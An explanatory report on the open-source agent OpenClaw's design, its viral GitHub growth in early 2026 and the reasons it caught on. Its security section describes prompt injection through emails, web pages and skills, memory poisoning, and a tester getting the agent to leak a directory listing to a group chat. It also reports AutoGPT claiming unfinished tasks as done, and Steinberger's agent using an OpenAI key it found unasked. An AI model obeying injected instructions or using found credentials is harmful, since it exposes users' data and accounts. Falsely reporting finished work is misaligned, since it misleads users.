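# Why OpenClaw went viral in early 2026: the lobster meme, the growth of its community and what users reported

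## What was OpenClaw, and how did it differ from a chatbot?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent, a program that lets a language model such as Claude or GPT take actions as well as answer questions. It runs on a machine its user controls, and the user gives it instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Its mascot is a space lobster. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025. In late January 2026, it changed its name twice in a week and became one of the fastest-growing projects ever on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Moltbook, a web forum for posts by AI agents, opened that same week.

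### From a WhatsApp relay to a personal assistant

Steinberger comes from rural Austria and studied at the Vienna University of Technology, according to a *Fortune* profile by Roytburg (2026). He spent 13 years building PSPDFKit, a company whose software lets other firms' apps display PDFs, and then sold his shares. In *Finding My Spark Again*, he says he was "very broken" afterwards, and that he partied, went through therapy and moved to another country but still felt empty. He returned to building software about three years later, in 2025, and by then language models could write much of the code for him.

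He had wanted an AI assistant since that April. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, an interview from February 2026, he recalls loading his WhatsApp messages into a model and asking what made a friendship meaningful. The answers brought his friends close to tears. He then dropped the idea because he assumed the big AI companies would all build such an assistant. In November, annoyed that it still did not exist, he made a first version in about an hour. It only passed the text of incoming WhatsApp messages to Claude Code, an agent for programmers from the AI company Anthropic, and sent the answers back to WhatsApp. Adding support for pictures took a few more hours.

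The relay could run commands on Steinberger's computer from the start because Claude Code already could. He discovered how far that ability went on a trip to Marrakesh, when he sent a voice message without thinking and got an answer, although he had never programmed the relay to handle voice messages. By the agent's own account, the message had arrived as a file with no extension. The agent recognised an audio format from the file's header, converted the recording with a program on the machine, found a key for OpenAI's services and sent the recording there to get a transcript. The story relies on Steinberger's memory and the agent's explanation of itself, so some details may be wrong, but none of the steps was unusual for a coding agent of the time. A chatbot without tools could only have replied that it could not read the file.

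The relay grew quickly. OpenClaw's *CLAWDIS* (2025), a copy of the project's front page from December 3, still describes a "WhatsApp-to-AI gateway". OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2025) dates a Mac companion app and a new central program, the gateway, to December 14. At about that time Krause, a programmer who shared a WhatsApp group with Steinberger and his bot, watched the bot gain cameras, a voice, its own monitor and an iPhone app, while four coding sessions ran in parallel to upgrade it. A volunteer sent a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that added the chat service Discord. Steinberger hesitated because the project was a WhatsApp relay, but then accepted it. He could work at this pace because he wrote hardly any code by hand. OpenAI's coding agent Codex generated or rewrote every line, and he admitted that he did not read all of it.

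The names changed along with the software. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recovered them, with dates, from the history of the README, the text on the project's front page:

| Name | First appears in the README | Description next to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Warelay | November 24, 2025 | WhatsApp relay |
| CLAWDIS | December 3, 2025 | WhatsApp gateway for AI agents; from December 19, personal AI assistant |
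| Clawdbot | January 4, 2026 | Personal AI assistant |
| Moltbot | January 27, 2026 | Personal AI assistant |
| OpenClaw | January 30, 2026 | Personal AI assistant |

### One request, step by step

On January 22, the blogger Michael Tsai (2026) quoted a description of the software as essentially two things: an agent that runs on the user's computer, and a gateway that lets the user talk to it from a messaging app. The gateway is a single program that runs all the time. According to Clawdbot's *Gateway architecture* (2026), a page of the project's January documentation, it maintains the connections to all the chat services and starts the agent's work. Users could run the software on a laptop, a rented server or, as many preferred, a Mac mini left on day and night.

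In a talk about the project, Steinberger described how his agent checked him in for a flight. It found his passport in Dropbox, got through the British Airways website with difficulty, and then sent him a chat message saying he was checked in, with some complaints about how the site was built.

Such a request starts as a chat message, and the gateway first checks who sent it. It sends unknown senders a short pairing code and doesn't process their message unless the owner approves. A message from the owner joins the main session, a single running conversation that by default includes all of the owner's direct chats from every app.

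The gateway then has to give the model information about its user. A language model keeps no memory from one session to the next, so the text it receives must include any information it needs. OpenClaw stores this information in plain text files on the user's machine. SOUL.md sets out the agent's character, tone and limits, USER.md describes the user, and memory.md holds lasting facts, preferences and decisions. A daily log records what happened. At the start of a session, the model reads the logs for today and yesterday along with the other files. Clawdbot's *AGENTS.md*, the file of standing instructions for the agent, includes the line "You are a fresh instance each session; continuity lives in these files." The model can also write to the files. If the user mentions on Monday that he prefers aisle seats, the model can add that to memory.md and read it on Friday before opening the airline's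 website.

Both the user and the agent can change the agent's behavior by editing a text file. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an explanation from Bau Lab, a Northeastern University research group that runs several of these agents, stresses that the mechanism is simple and that edits take effect without any programming.

OpenClaw also gave the model skills, which were folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for carrying out particular kinds of task. The core set in January covered Gmail, Google Calendar, iMessage, Spotify, Sonos speakers, Philips Hue lamps, security cameras and bed temperature. Users could share more skills through a public registry, ClawHub, and when the registry was switched on, the agent could search it and fetch new skills by itself.

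The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI and cannot act directly on the user's machine. It sends back text, which can include a request to use a tool, for example to run a command, open a page or read a file. OpenClaw carries out the request on the user's machine and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next action. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this alternation of reasoning and action as the common pattern of modern agents. For the check-in, it would mean searching Dropbox, opening the airline's page, filling in a field, reading the error that comes back and trying something else. The loop ends when the model writes an ordinary reply, which the gateway sends to the chat, so the user sees only their own message and that reply.

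Scientific American's *OpenClaw* says the software differs from a chatbot in that it carries out tasks instead of telling the user how to do them. Its reporter tried the software on everyday errands. During setup it asked for a name, a personality and a "vibe", and the reporter chose "Cy", "AI assistant" and "sharp and efficient". When the reporter forwarded voice memos, Cy downloaded and installed transcription software and used it to turn them into a document on the desktop. Later the reporter asked Cy to set up whatever it needed to make phone calls and went back to writing, and some time afterwards the phone rang.

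OpenClaw differed from a chatbot, but the distinction was not entirely clear-cut. It ran on the same Claude or GPT models that answered questions in their makers' own chatbots, and Claude Code had been running commands for programmers before Steinberger connected it to WhatsApp. OpenClaw put such an agent on a machine that stayed on, gave it files to use as memory, made it easy to reach through a chat app, and let it message users first.

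### The heartbeat

A language model produces text only in response to text, so a chatbot sits idle until its user writes to it. OpenClaw has a timer, called the heartbeat, that sends the model a message in the user's place. Clawdbot's *Heartbeat (Gateway)*, another page of the January documentation, gives the default interval as 30 minutes. The message instructs the model to read a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, if there is one, to consider outstanding tasks, and to "Checkup sometimes on your human" during the day. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a set code word and the gateway discards the reply. Otherwise, the model leaves out the code word and the gateway delivers the reply to whichever chat app the user last used.

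Suppose a user has connected her email and written one line in HEARTBEAT.md telling the agent to look for new mail that cannot wait until the evening. At 10:00 the timer fires. The model reads the line, uses the mail skill to fetch new messages, finds only a newsletter and a receipt, and returns the code word, so she gets no message. At 10:30 the timer fires again, and the model finds an airline's email moving tomorrow's flight from 9:15 to 6:40. It writes a short message giving the new time and offering to move her taxi. The message arrives on WhatsApp, where she was last in touch with the agent. She had not asked about the flight and did not yet know that its time had changed.

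A timer prompted the model, which answered as it would any other prompt, but on her phone it looked as if the agent had noticed something and decided to message her. At one check every half hour, there are 48 a day, so if this was the day's only alert, the other 47 checks left no trace in her chat. I suspect much of the impression that the agent acted on its own came from her not seeing those checks.

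If the assistant sent a message every half hour to report that nothing had happened, users would recognize it as a scheduled job. The impression that it is more than that has some basis, because the model decides which mail is urgent without anyone having to write a rule about flight changes.

The checks also run in the main session, where the model can see the earlier conversation, so it can come back to something the user mentioned that morning. Steinberger calls all this "proactive". His own agent tells him to go to bed when a program on his Mac shows that he is still working, and reminds him of his promises to go to the gym. Each check is a full run of the model, which costs money even when the user gets no message.

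### What the user hands over

OpenClaw is free, but the user pays for the model, either through a subscription or through an API key that the provider bills by the token, a small unit of text. In the README preserved in a copy of Clawdbot, Steinberger recommends a paid Anthropic plan with Claude Opus 4.5, partly because he thought it handled long texts well and partly because he thought it was better at resisting manipulation.

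The larger drawback was the agent's access to the user's computer and accounts. According to Clawdbot's *Security*, the agent could run any command on the machine, read and write files, use the network and, if WhatsApp was connected, message anyone. If it controlled a browser in which the user was logged in to a shop or a bank, it could use those accounts too. By default, tools in the owner's own session ran directly on the machine with full access. Users could isolate the agent from the rest of the computer in a sandbox, but they had to set it up themselves. Steinberger said his own agent "can pretty much do what I can do".

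OpenClaw's announcement of its final name presents local operation as a form of control: "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." The memory files and keys stay on hardware the user chooses. But when the model runs on a provider's servers, the agent has to send every email or document the model reads there, so running the agent at home keeps much less private than the slogan may suggest.

The agent's access also puts the user at risk from other people. On the project's first day, a friendly tester asked the agent to run a command listing everything in the home directory, and the agent posted the whole list, including project names and the system layout, to a group chat. The request took no technical skill. According to the security page, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

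Strangers can try the same thing without messaging the agent, through an attack called prompt injection. They hide instructions in an email, a web page or a skill so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. This works because the model receives instructions and content as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Steinberger calls the problem unsolved in his documentation and his January announcement.

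The pairing codes help little here, because they check who is writing to the agent, not what it reads. In the flight example, the agent has to open mail from unknown senders, or it would miss the airline's notice. Anyone with the user's address can therefore send text to a model that can run commands. Jin and colleagues add that memory can make the damage last, since an instruction saved in the stored files may affect the agent's behavior in later sessions.

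A user could reduce the danger by giving the agent less access. The security page suggests using a separate phone number and a browser profile without personal accounts, running risky commands in a sandbox, and keeping secrets out of folders the agent can reach. With all these restrictions in place, the agent could not have found Steinberger's passport.

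## How fast did it grow, and how did word travel?

For two months after its first release, OpenClaw had a small, mostly technical audience. Then, in the last week of January 2026, GitHub users began starring it about 20,000 times a day. A star is a one-click bookmark, so it shows that someone noticed the project, not that they installed it. But GitHub displays the total publicly, and several people noted it on known dates, so stars are the best record of when the excitement rose and fell.

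### The count from January to March

There is little evidence about the quiet weeks. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu et al., 2026), a paper that classifies AI agents using OpenClaw as its case study, shows the star count nearly flat through December and most of January. BestHub's *When OpenClaw Overtook React* puts the total at 1,000 on January 24 but gives no source. The true number may have been higher, because in a talk from the Clawdbot period Steinberger mentioned 20 to 30 new pull requests a day, which would be a lot for a project with 1,000 stars.

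The first firm number comes from GitHub, where the Clawdbot page showed 31,795 stars on January 26. *Users flock to open source Moltbot for always-on AI, despite major risks* (Creative Collaboration, 2026), a news report dated January 28, said the project had recently passed 69,000. Willison reported over 114,000 on January 30 in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), and 196,000 on February 15. In *OpenClaw Just Passed React*, Griffiths queried GitHub's API on March 2 and got 247,191.

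| Date (2026) | Stars | Average gain per day since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 31,795 | | Clawdbot page on GitHub |
| January 28 | 69,000 | 18,600 | Creative Collaboration |
| January 30 | 114,000 | 22,500 | Willison |
| February 15 | 196,000 | 5,100 | Willison |
| February 24 | 224,000 | 3,100 | Li and colleagues |
| March 2 | 247,191 | 3,900 | Griffiths |

Most of these counts are rounded, and the hour of each reading is unknown, so the difference between 18,600 and 22,500 a day means little. From January 26 to 30, the project gained about 82,000 stars, or 20,600 a day, and growth probably peaked during those four days. Over the next 16 days the rate fell to a quarter of that. It then stayed between 3,000 and 4,000 a day into early March, whereas interest in a one-week fad would have kept falling. The slowdown came later. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral.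 Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) gives about 388,000 stars for August 26, and Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) lists only 4,855 new ones in the 61 days to November 15, about 80 a day.

Li and colleagues date the take-off to January 29, the day they say the project took its final name, OpenClaw. But the project had 31,795 stars three days earlier and 69,000 while it was still called Moltbot, so the new name cannot have set off the surge. Their February average of about 6,600 stars a day is also too high. Assuming a total of 60,000 on February 2 reproduces that figure, but the project had already passed 114,000 by January 30. From then until March 3, when they put the total at 250,829, it gained an average of about 4,300 stars a day.

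### Testing the records

Li and colleagues also repeat a popular figure of 710 stars an hour, which they call unprecedented on GitHub. They give the same rate as 17,084 stars a day within the first 48 hours after the last renaming. That would total 34,168 stars in two days, so the hourly figure looks like an average over the 48 hours rather than a peak. The counts for January 26 to 30 give a higher average of about 856 stars an hour over four days.

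AutoGPT, an AI agent that went viral in April 2023, received 1,231 stars in its busiest hour, according to *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026). That is more than OpenClaw's 710 an hour, but 710 is an average, and OpenClaw's busiest hour may have been higher than AutoGPT's.

*How OpenClaw Overtook React as GitHub's Fastest‑Growing Project*, in AI Insight Log, makes a second claim, that the project reached 100,000 stars in under 48 hours. That would take more than 2,000 stars an hour, about three times the popular hourly figure. The dated counts rule it out, because the project already had nearly 32,000 stars on January 26 and gained only 82,000 in the next four days. BestHub's timeline has the project crossing 100,000 on January 29 to 30, and the claim may have started when someone mistook those two dates for the length of the whole climb.

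*The lobster in the machine*, a page from the United Nations University, gives a third version, 60,000 stars in 72 hours. That is about right for the busiest days, since three days at 20,600 stars a day make 61,800, but it would be wrong to say the project went from zero to 60,000 in that time.

The claim of 25,310 stars in one day is harder to judge. BestHub and AI Insight Log both date it to January 26 and call it a GitHub record, but neither names a source. The size is believable, since it is only about a quarter above the four-day average. GitHub showed 31,795 stars at some point on January 26, so for the date to be right, the project must have started that day with at least about 6,500. That is possible, but confirming it would require daily star counts. AI Insight Log's arithmetic is also unreliable, since it reports a gain of 245,000 stars in two months, or about 4,100 a day, but gives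 the daily average as 1,667.

The comparisons with older software use better numbers. Tianzhou reports in *OpenClaw Surpasses Linux to Become the 14th Most-Starred GitHub Project* that OpenClaw had about 224,000 stars to the Linux kernel's 218,000 when it overtook the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Griffiths dates this to mid-February, but OpenClaw had 196,000 stars on February 15 and needed roughly another week to pass the kernel. By March 2, when React had 243,438 stars, OpenClaw had also passed that widely used library for building web pages. Tianzhou says in *OpenClaw Surpasses React to Become the Most-Starred Software Project on GitHub* that the two milestones were about a week apart.

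OpenClaw became the most-starred software project on GitHub, though a list of programming tutorials had the most stars overall, with 470,000. Griffiths found that only 7 of the top 20 projects were programs people could install. Most of the others were collections of links and learning material.

The comparison is also uneven. Li and colleagues compare OpenClaw's rise with 30 years of Linux, but Griffiths points out that GitHub opened in 2008 and introduced stars in August 2012, so nobody could star Linux for most of its first two decades. React started collecting stars in 2013, when GitHub had far fewer users. Griffiths estimates that OpenClaw had four to five times as many potential users to draw on. That explains some of the difference in speed but far from all of it, since React averaged about 50 stars a day over 13 years and OpenClaw averaged about 2,500 a day over its first 98 days.

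GitHub calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in its history. The company has the data to know, but it doesn't say which measure it used, and the answer depends on the measure. Griffiths recalls *996.ICU*, a protest page by Chinese programmers against overwork, which reached 250,000 stars in about three months in 2019. OpenClaw took 99 days from its first version to reach that number, so by this measure the two grew at about the same speed.

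OpenClaw gained about 192,000 stars in the 29 days after January 26, far more than the 111,967 that Zhang and colleagues count in AutoGPT's best month. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), a study of why and how people star projects, gives the code of the Apollo 11 guidance computer as an example of viral growth because it gained 19,270 stars in two weeks. OpenClaw gained about that many in a day at its peak.

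### What the other numbers add

Griffiths calls a star the easiest way to tell the internet "I noticed this", and admits to starring projects without ever opening them. A fork, which copies a project's code to another user's account, takes a little more intent. Programmers usually make one to change the software or prepare a pull request. On January 26, Clawdbot had 3,644 forks, or 11 for every 100 stars. Samer reports in *OpenClaw Surpasses React as GitHub's Most-Starred Software Project* that by March 3 it had 48,274, or 19 for every 100 stars. Forks therefore grew faster than stars, perhaps because later arrivals were keener to work on the code, or because people who had starred it in January came back in February to change it.

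In the announcement of its final name, OpenClaw also claimed 2 million website visitors in one week. That is up to 20 visitors for every star the project had at the time, which is plausible because people can read a web page without having an account or deciding to star the project. But the announcement does not explain how Steinberger counted visitors. Website statistics can count someone twice if they visit on a phone and a laptop, and many visitors leave without trying the software.

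Downloads are a closer measure of use than stars, since a person has to fetch the software before running it, but updates and automatic systems can fetch the same package repeatedly. Downloads can also rank projects very differently from stars. Li and colleagues give LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, about 30,000 stars but 34.5 million downloads a month. In covering OpenClaw's first weeks, bloggers and reporters mostly quoted stars, so there is good evidence of the attention it received but poor evidence of how many people installed it.

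Bug reports are some evidence that people were running the software, since someone who reports a bug has usually tried the program. A commenter in the Clawdbot thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, counted 300 open issues on January 26 and more than 650 two days later, a period in which stars roughly doubled. An AI had written at least one of these reports. According to *After the Party* (2026), new issues and pull requests peaked in March, well after the days when the project gained the most stars.

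OpenClaw had few contributors relative to its number of stars. Zhang and colleagues find about 9 code contributors per 1,000 stars for AutoGPT and 41 for LangChain, an older toolkit with steadier growth. On February 15, Willison counted 600 contributors to OpenClaw, or about 3 per 1,000 stars. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenClaw, which was less than three months old, and the two counts may define a contributor differently.

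### Could the stars have been fake?

Some people buy stars to make a project look popular. The best-known attempt to measure this is a December 2024 study that used a tool called StarScout. The tool searched GitHub's records for accounts that did almost nothing except give stars, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. The study identified six million suspected fake stars between 2019 and 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues. Apart from malicious projects, AI projects were the largest group of recipients. The study ended before OpenClaw existed, so it shows only that there was a market for fake stars.

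On January 26 a Hacker News commenter wrote that the "sudden prevalence of Clawdbot everywhere feels like tactical astroturfing", meaning a paid campaign disguised as popular enthusiasm. Another commenter agreed after two days of excited YouTube videos, and found it odd that free software had so much marketing. Neither offered evidence beyond how suddenly the attention had appeared.

Zhang and colleagues ran their own test for suspicious stars on 15 agent frameworks. It looks for three signs:

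- the account was no more than seven days old when it gave the star;
- the account's profile was completely empty;
- the project received at least 50 stars in the same hour.

A star with two or more of these signs counts as anomalous. The test flagged 27.7 percent of the stars on Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, and 16.8 percent of those on AutoGPT. OpenClaw was not among the 15 tested, and no published study appears to have examined its stars.

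Running the same test on OpenClaw would reveal little about whether its stars were bought. The project averaged at least 130 stars an hour in every interval between January 26 and March 2, so most of its stars would show the third sign. Any of those that came from an account with an empty profile would count as anomalous. Such accounts gave 28 percent of AutoGPT's stars. If OpenClaw's audience was similar, the test would flag more than a quarter of its stars even if nobody had bought any. Zhang and colleagues also note that real viral interest arrives in bursts.

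Some of the stars may have been bought, but purchased stars are unlikely to account for most of the growth. The best evidence is other activity from the same days that would have been harder to buy. People filed hundreds of bug reports, and one Hacker News commenter had spent over $300 on model use in two days.

### From a circle of followers to the press

Word spread first among people who already followed Steinberger or AI coding. Steinberger says he tweets a lot, and in his talk he said people on Twitter kept discussing Clawdbot as though a whole company had made it. The project's Discord server also helped. By January 27 it was busy enough for members to brainstorm a new name there at five in the morning, but how many people it reached earlier in the month is unknown. One Hacker News commenter had copied the code when the project was called Warelay or CLAWDIS, mainly for its WhatsApp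 connection, and had since turned it into an assistant for the whole family.

On January 20, Federico Viticci, who runs the Apple-focused site MacStories, published *Clawdbot showed me what the future of personal AI assistants looks like* (2026). He had tried the software because he "kept seeing Clawdbot being mentioned by people I follow" and eventually gave in to peer pressure. By then, he wrote, it had been very popular "in certain AI communities" for a few weeks. He had used it for about a week and gone through 180 million tokens. He called it a nerdy project that would not overtake the big chatbots any time soon, but said it had fundamentally changed his idea of a personal assistant.

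Two other writers then cited his review as their introduction to the software. Gruber (2026), whose blog many Apple enthusiasts read, linked to it on January 26 and called it the first thing that had really helped him start to understand the software. He thought interest was "skyrocketing", but mostly among people who already understood what the software was. In Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot*, the technology columnist Casey Newton recalls reading the review the week before and knowing at once that he was "in trouble", because he can rarely resist new software. These accounts, written at the time, are the evidence that word spread from social media to a specialist reviewer, and from him to a wider press.

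The cause of the jump around January 24 to 26 is much less certain. Viticci's review may have contributed, but the only evidence is that it came out a few days earlier. The main Hacker News thread, which dates from January 26 and drew 405 points and 261 comments, probably sped up growth that had already started. The project already had 31,795 GitHub stars that day, and many commenters clearly knew the software already. One had submitted a first pull request two days earlier, and the commenter with the $300 bill had been running it for two days.

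Video was part of that wave. The Hacker News commenter who complained about YouTube also admitted clicking through to the discussion because of the videos. Corbridge describes a similar route in *Update #37*. He saw a post showing the project's steep star chart, decided that anything growing that fast was worth a look, and went to YouTube, where he found videos only hours old and watched them all.

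Corbridge's account suggests that the star count itself helped spread the word. *Star History Monthly Feb 2026* (Adela, 2026) reports that Steinberger had put a live chart of the stars on the project's front page. Every wave of new stars made the chart steeper, and a steeper chart was more likely to be shared. GitHub's trending list, which shows projects that are quickly gaining attention, could work in the same way, and OpenClaw reached first place on it on three days between the end of January and September. Nobody has measured how many stars came from this loop, but it would help explain how growth could reach 20,000 stars a day without one obvious cause.

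Of all the channels, demonstrations on X have the influence that is hardest to measure. Hacker News commenters refer to "all the twitter hype", and Griffiths mentions a mother on X whose agent managed shopping lists and children's activities through a WhatsApp group. Posts like that made the software easy to picture, but no count connects them to stars or installations.

The general press covered the project last. By the January 28 report, it had passed 69,000 stars, more than double the count two days before, and Scientific American's article put the count above 116,000. The press therefore cannot have started the surge, though it may have helped keep growth at several thousand stars a day in February. Moltbook also opened on January 28, so the star totals alone cannot separate its effect from that of the news coverage.

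### Mac minis, Cloudflare and the Super Bowl

People also pointed to events outside GitHub as proof of demand. The most popular example was a rush to buy Mac minis, Apple's small desktop computers, to run the agent. Viticci ran his on a new Mac mini that was not his main machine, and other early users mention the same setup, though one Hacker News commenter planned to use a Mac mini already in the house. These accounts show that the Mac mini was a fashionable choice, but it would take figures from Apple or its retailers to show that OpenClaw raised sales.

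Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, published moltworker, a way to run OpenClaw on that network instead of at home. Adela puts the cost of running it around the clock at about $34.50 a month, plus a $5 subscription. Cloudflare described it as a proof of concept that "may break without notice", but publishing it shows that the company saw interest worth responding to. The claim that OpenClaw raised Cloudflare's share price is much more speculative. Share prices move for many reasons at once, so a rise in the same week as the excitement would show only that the two happened together.

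The Super Bowl advertisement was for AI.com, whose founder, Kris Marszalek, had paid $70 million for the web address. Marszalek described the service as an easy and secure version of OpenClaw for people without technical skills. Willison found the commercial extremely vague and noted on February 15 that visitors could do nothing on the site except reserve a username. "Looks like vaporware to me," he wrote. The advertisement shows that within weeks someone wealthy wanted to be associated with OpenClaw, but it is weak evidence of how many people were using the software. It also came after the period when stars had grown fastest.

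## Why did it catch on when earlier agents had not?

AutoGPT, another open-source agent, went viral on GitHub before OpenClaw did, in April 2023, but most people who tried it soon gave up on it.

### What AutoGPT promised

Anyone using a chatbot for a long task in 2023 had to read each answer and write the next prompt. With AutoGPT, the user typed in an objective, and the program wrote the follow-up prompts until the task was complete. Robots Cooking's *From AutoGPT to OpenClaw* repeats TechCrunch's description of it as "a companion bot that instructs GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 what to do". AutoGPT could also go online and write code.

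In practice it often got stuck in loops, made things up or accomplished nothing useful, and users still paid for the tokens. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, adds that the agent tended to report finishing tasks it had not finished. He warned the US Senate about its security in May 2023, but it was too unreliable to cause much chaos, and people had largely forgotten it by the end of that year.

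Errors hurt an agent more than a chatbot because they add up over a long task. If a job takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an agent whose model gets each step right 90 percent of the time will succeed in about 12 of 100 attempts. At 99 percent, it will succeed in about 82. A modest improvement in the model can therefore make an agent reliable enough for people to keep using it. A good model also detects failed steps and tries another way instead of repeating them in a loop, which improves the odds beyond this simple calculation.

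According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, OpenClaw's one critical advantage over AutoGPT was better models, which could chain tools together and recover from errors. The article's examples are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the earlier Opus 4.5 was good enough for Viticci's enthusiastic review in January. Steinberger's agent showed this ability to recover when he sent it a voice message in Marrakesh. It found that its preferred transcription program was not installed, so it sent the file to OpenAI instead. Steinberger thinks this ability came from training on code, because a model that is good at programming has to be good at solving problems in general.

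Running an agent still cost money. When people complained about how many tokens OpenClaw used, Steinberger answered that they used so many because they loved using the software. That was a convenient answer for him, but many of OpenClaw's users evidently thought they were getting something for their money, whereas AutoGPT's users had refused to pay for an agent that got stuck in loops.

### What else was on offer in January

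Better models can explain why OpenClaw did better than AutoGPT, but not why it drew more excitement than products from the companies that made those models. Anthropic had Claude Code and the newer Cowork, a similar agent for general office work, and OpenAI had Codex. Krebs on Security (2026) points out that Claude and Microsoft's Copilot could also manage an inbox or run programs, but that OpenClaw did not wait for commands.

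The chat app was a clear difference from earlier agents. Newton found Moltbot very similar to Claude Code, but liked being able to message it from a phone. Steinberger used his relay constantly in Marrakesh, partly because WhatsApp worked on a shaky connection. A chat also meant users didn't have to think about folders, sessions or models. In late February, Willison named control from a phone as one of OpenClaw's big selling points and scheduled tasks as the "other killer feature". Anthropic introduced versions of both that same week, about a month after OpenClaw's surge; its own agents had offered neither in January. The phone control was still unreliable, and Cowork skipped scheduled tasks while the computer was asleep.

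Scheduled tasks and the heartbeat made the agent proactive. A scheduled task runs at a time the user sets, for example to check email at six every morning and draft replies. The heartbeat lets the model decide more for itself, though Steinberger admits that the model rarely made use of it. Every half hour, his first version told the model to surprise him. When he was in hospital for a shoulder operation, it messaged him to ask if he was okay. He thinks such messages make the agent more relatable. They also make good stories, which may have mattered more for the agent's spread than how often the messages arrived.

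Memory is a weaker explanation. OpenClaw's memory appealed to Newton because Claude Code forgot much of what happened in each session. But the programmer uzyn, in *Who is OpenClaw for?*, argues that ChatGPT's memory works the same way as OpenClaw's. The main difference was that users held OpenClaw's notes as files and could take them elsewhere.

One attraction of running on the user's own machine was that the agent could do more. In OpenClaw Tutorials' *OpenClaw Interview*, a transcript of a conversation with the startup investor Y Combinator, Steinberger calls running locally his "big difference", because an agent on your computer can do anything you can do there. When a friend of his asked the agent to search the friend's computer and write an account of his past year, it found voice recordings the friend had made every Sunday and forgotten about.

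The other attraction was ownership. *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?* (Battelle, 2026) suggests that OpenClaw's independence from the big technology companies may have been its most important feature. It quotes the technology writer Om Malik: "You own it. You aim it. No subscription." That was only partly true, because most users still paid to use a model they didn't own. Independence also doesn't explain why AutoGPT faded, since it was open source too.

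The freedom to alter the code mattered more in 2026 than in 2023. Steinberger gave the agent information about its own source code and documentation, so a user who disliked something could ask the agent to change it. People who had never written software then sent him pull requests, which he calls "prompt requests", and he admits that many were poor. These requests are good evidence that the openness attracted people beyond the usual programmers, but most of those people must have installed the software before they could benefit from being able to change it.

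### Did the large companies hold back?

Building OpenClaw didn't require a large company's resources, so it is odd that no large company released something like it first. One explanation is risk. A company with millions of customers has to answer for the damage if an agent with this much access leaks a password, whereas a hobbyist can point to the warnings in the project's documentation. In IBM's *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents*, researcher Kaoutar El Maghraoui describes a common industry assumption, which OpenClaw did not follow, that the provider must tightly control the model, memory, tools and security to make an agent safe.

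Steinberger's caution supports this explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that when he joined OpenAI in February, he said he wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", and that this would need much more thought about safety. Anthropic's phone control also supports it, because at launch the user had to approve every new action.

But the companies had already accepted much of the risk in their products for programmers. Claude Code and Codex both had a setting that turned off requests for permission, and Steinberger says the engineers he knows all use it. Fear of accidents is therefore a good explanation for why the companies did not sell an unsupervised agent to the general public, but not for why Claude Code had no timer. The companies may not have realized how many people wanted one.

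Steinberger told Lex Fridman that he beat the companies because "they all take themselves too serious." He wanted the project to be fun and weird, including its space lobster, and thinks it is hard to compete with someone who is only there to have fun. He gave Y Combinator a different explanation, that OpenClaw runs on your own computer, so he has no single explanation himself. It is also hard to test whether having fun contributed to the success, because people who enjoyed working on projects that failed are seldom interviewed about them.

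### Why late January?

Most of these explanations were already true in December, when OpenClaw was public and few people cared.

| Explanation | Already true in December 2025? |
|---|---|
| Capable models | Yes; the voice message dates from the project's first weeks |
| Chat app | Yes; WhatsApp from November, Telegram by December 8 |
| Memory | Probably; Steinberger's own agent had such files before he made templates for others |
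| Proactive messages | Probably; he dates the hospital message to a few months before February |
| Own machine and data | Yes |
| Code that users can alter | Yes |
| Steinberger's existing audience | Yes |
| Easier installation | No; he started on it in January |
| A public demonstration | No; his bot met strangers on Discord from about January 1 |
| Enthusiastic videos and reviews | Hardly; he dates his first real influencer to January |

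Steinberger's existing audience doesn't explain why OpenClaw caught on any better than the product does. He had followers among developers, and friends at Twitter and GitHub. But Roytburg counts OpenClaw as Steinberger's 44th AI-related project, and Steinberger had spent two months of 2025 on VibeTunnel, a tool for controlling a computer's command line from a web browser. His Y Combinator interviewer remembers that nobody paid attention to it. His followers can explain how OpenClaw got useful first testers, but he had those followers for the other projects too.

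Installation became easier. For a long time, users had to download the source code, build the program and start it with typed commands. By the last weekend of January, Newton could install it with a single command and connect it to email, a calendar and several other services in about ten minutes. Willison still thought its adoption was incredible "given the friction involved in setting it up". Both accounts are reasonable because the difficulty depended on the user's experience. Newton already used Claude Code and had API keys for three companies' models, while newcomers on Discord were asking what a terminal was. These newcomers installed the software even though Steinberger told them not to use it yet.

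People put up with the difficult installation, which suggests that they wanted the product badly and were not drawn by convenience. Steinberger set up OpenClaw on Windows for a non-technical friend and paid for the friend's first subscription. Within days the friend was building small tools with it and had moved to a plan costing 200 euros a month. This is only one case, and the friend had the inventor on hand to help, but it suggests that difficult installation was keeping willing users away. Making installation easier in January would have let some of them in.

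The public demonstration also showed people what was good about the agent, which Steinberger had spent weeks trying to explain on Twitter without anyone understanding. He put it in a public Discord channel and told it to answer everyone but obey only him. Visitors watched him use it to build the software and tried to hack it. By his later account, reported in the newsletter The AI Corner, he shut the program down at seven one morning in early January and went to bed, but he had set it up to restart automatically, so it kept chatting with strangers. Ten hours later he came back to about 800 messages, read them all and found no damage.

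He calls that night the moment the project went viral. The star count stayed nearly flat for most of that month, so the night cannot have set off the surge directly. More likely, it gave him people who could explain the project for him, and he says it gained speed from then on.

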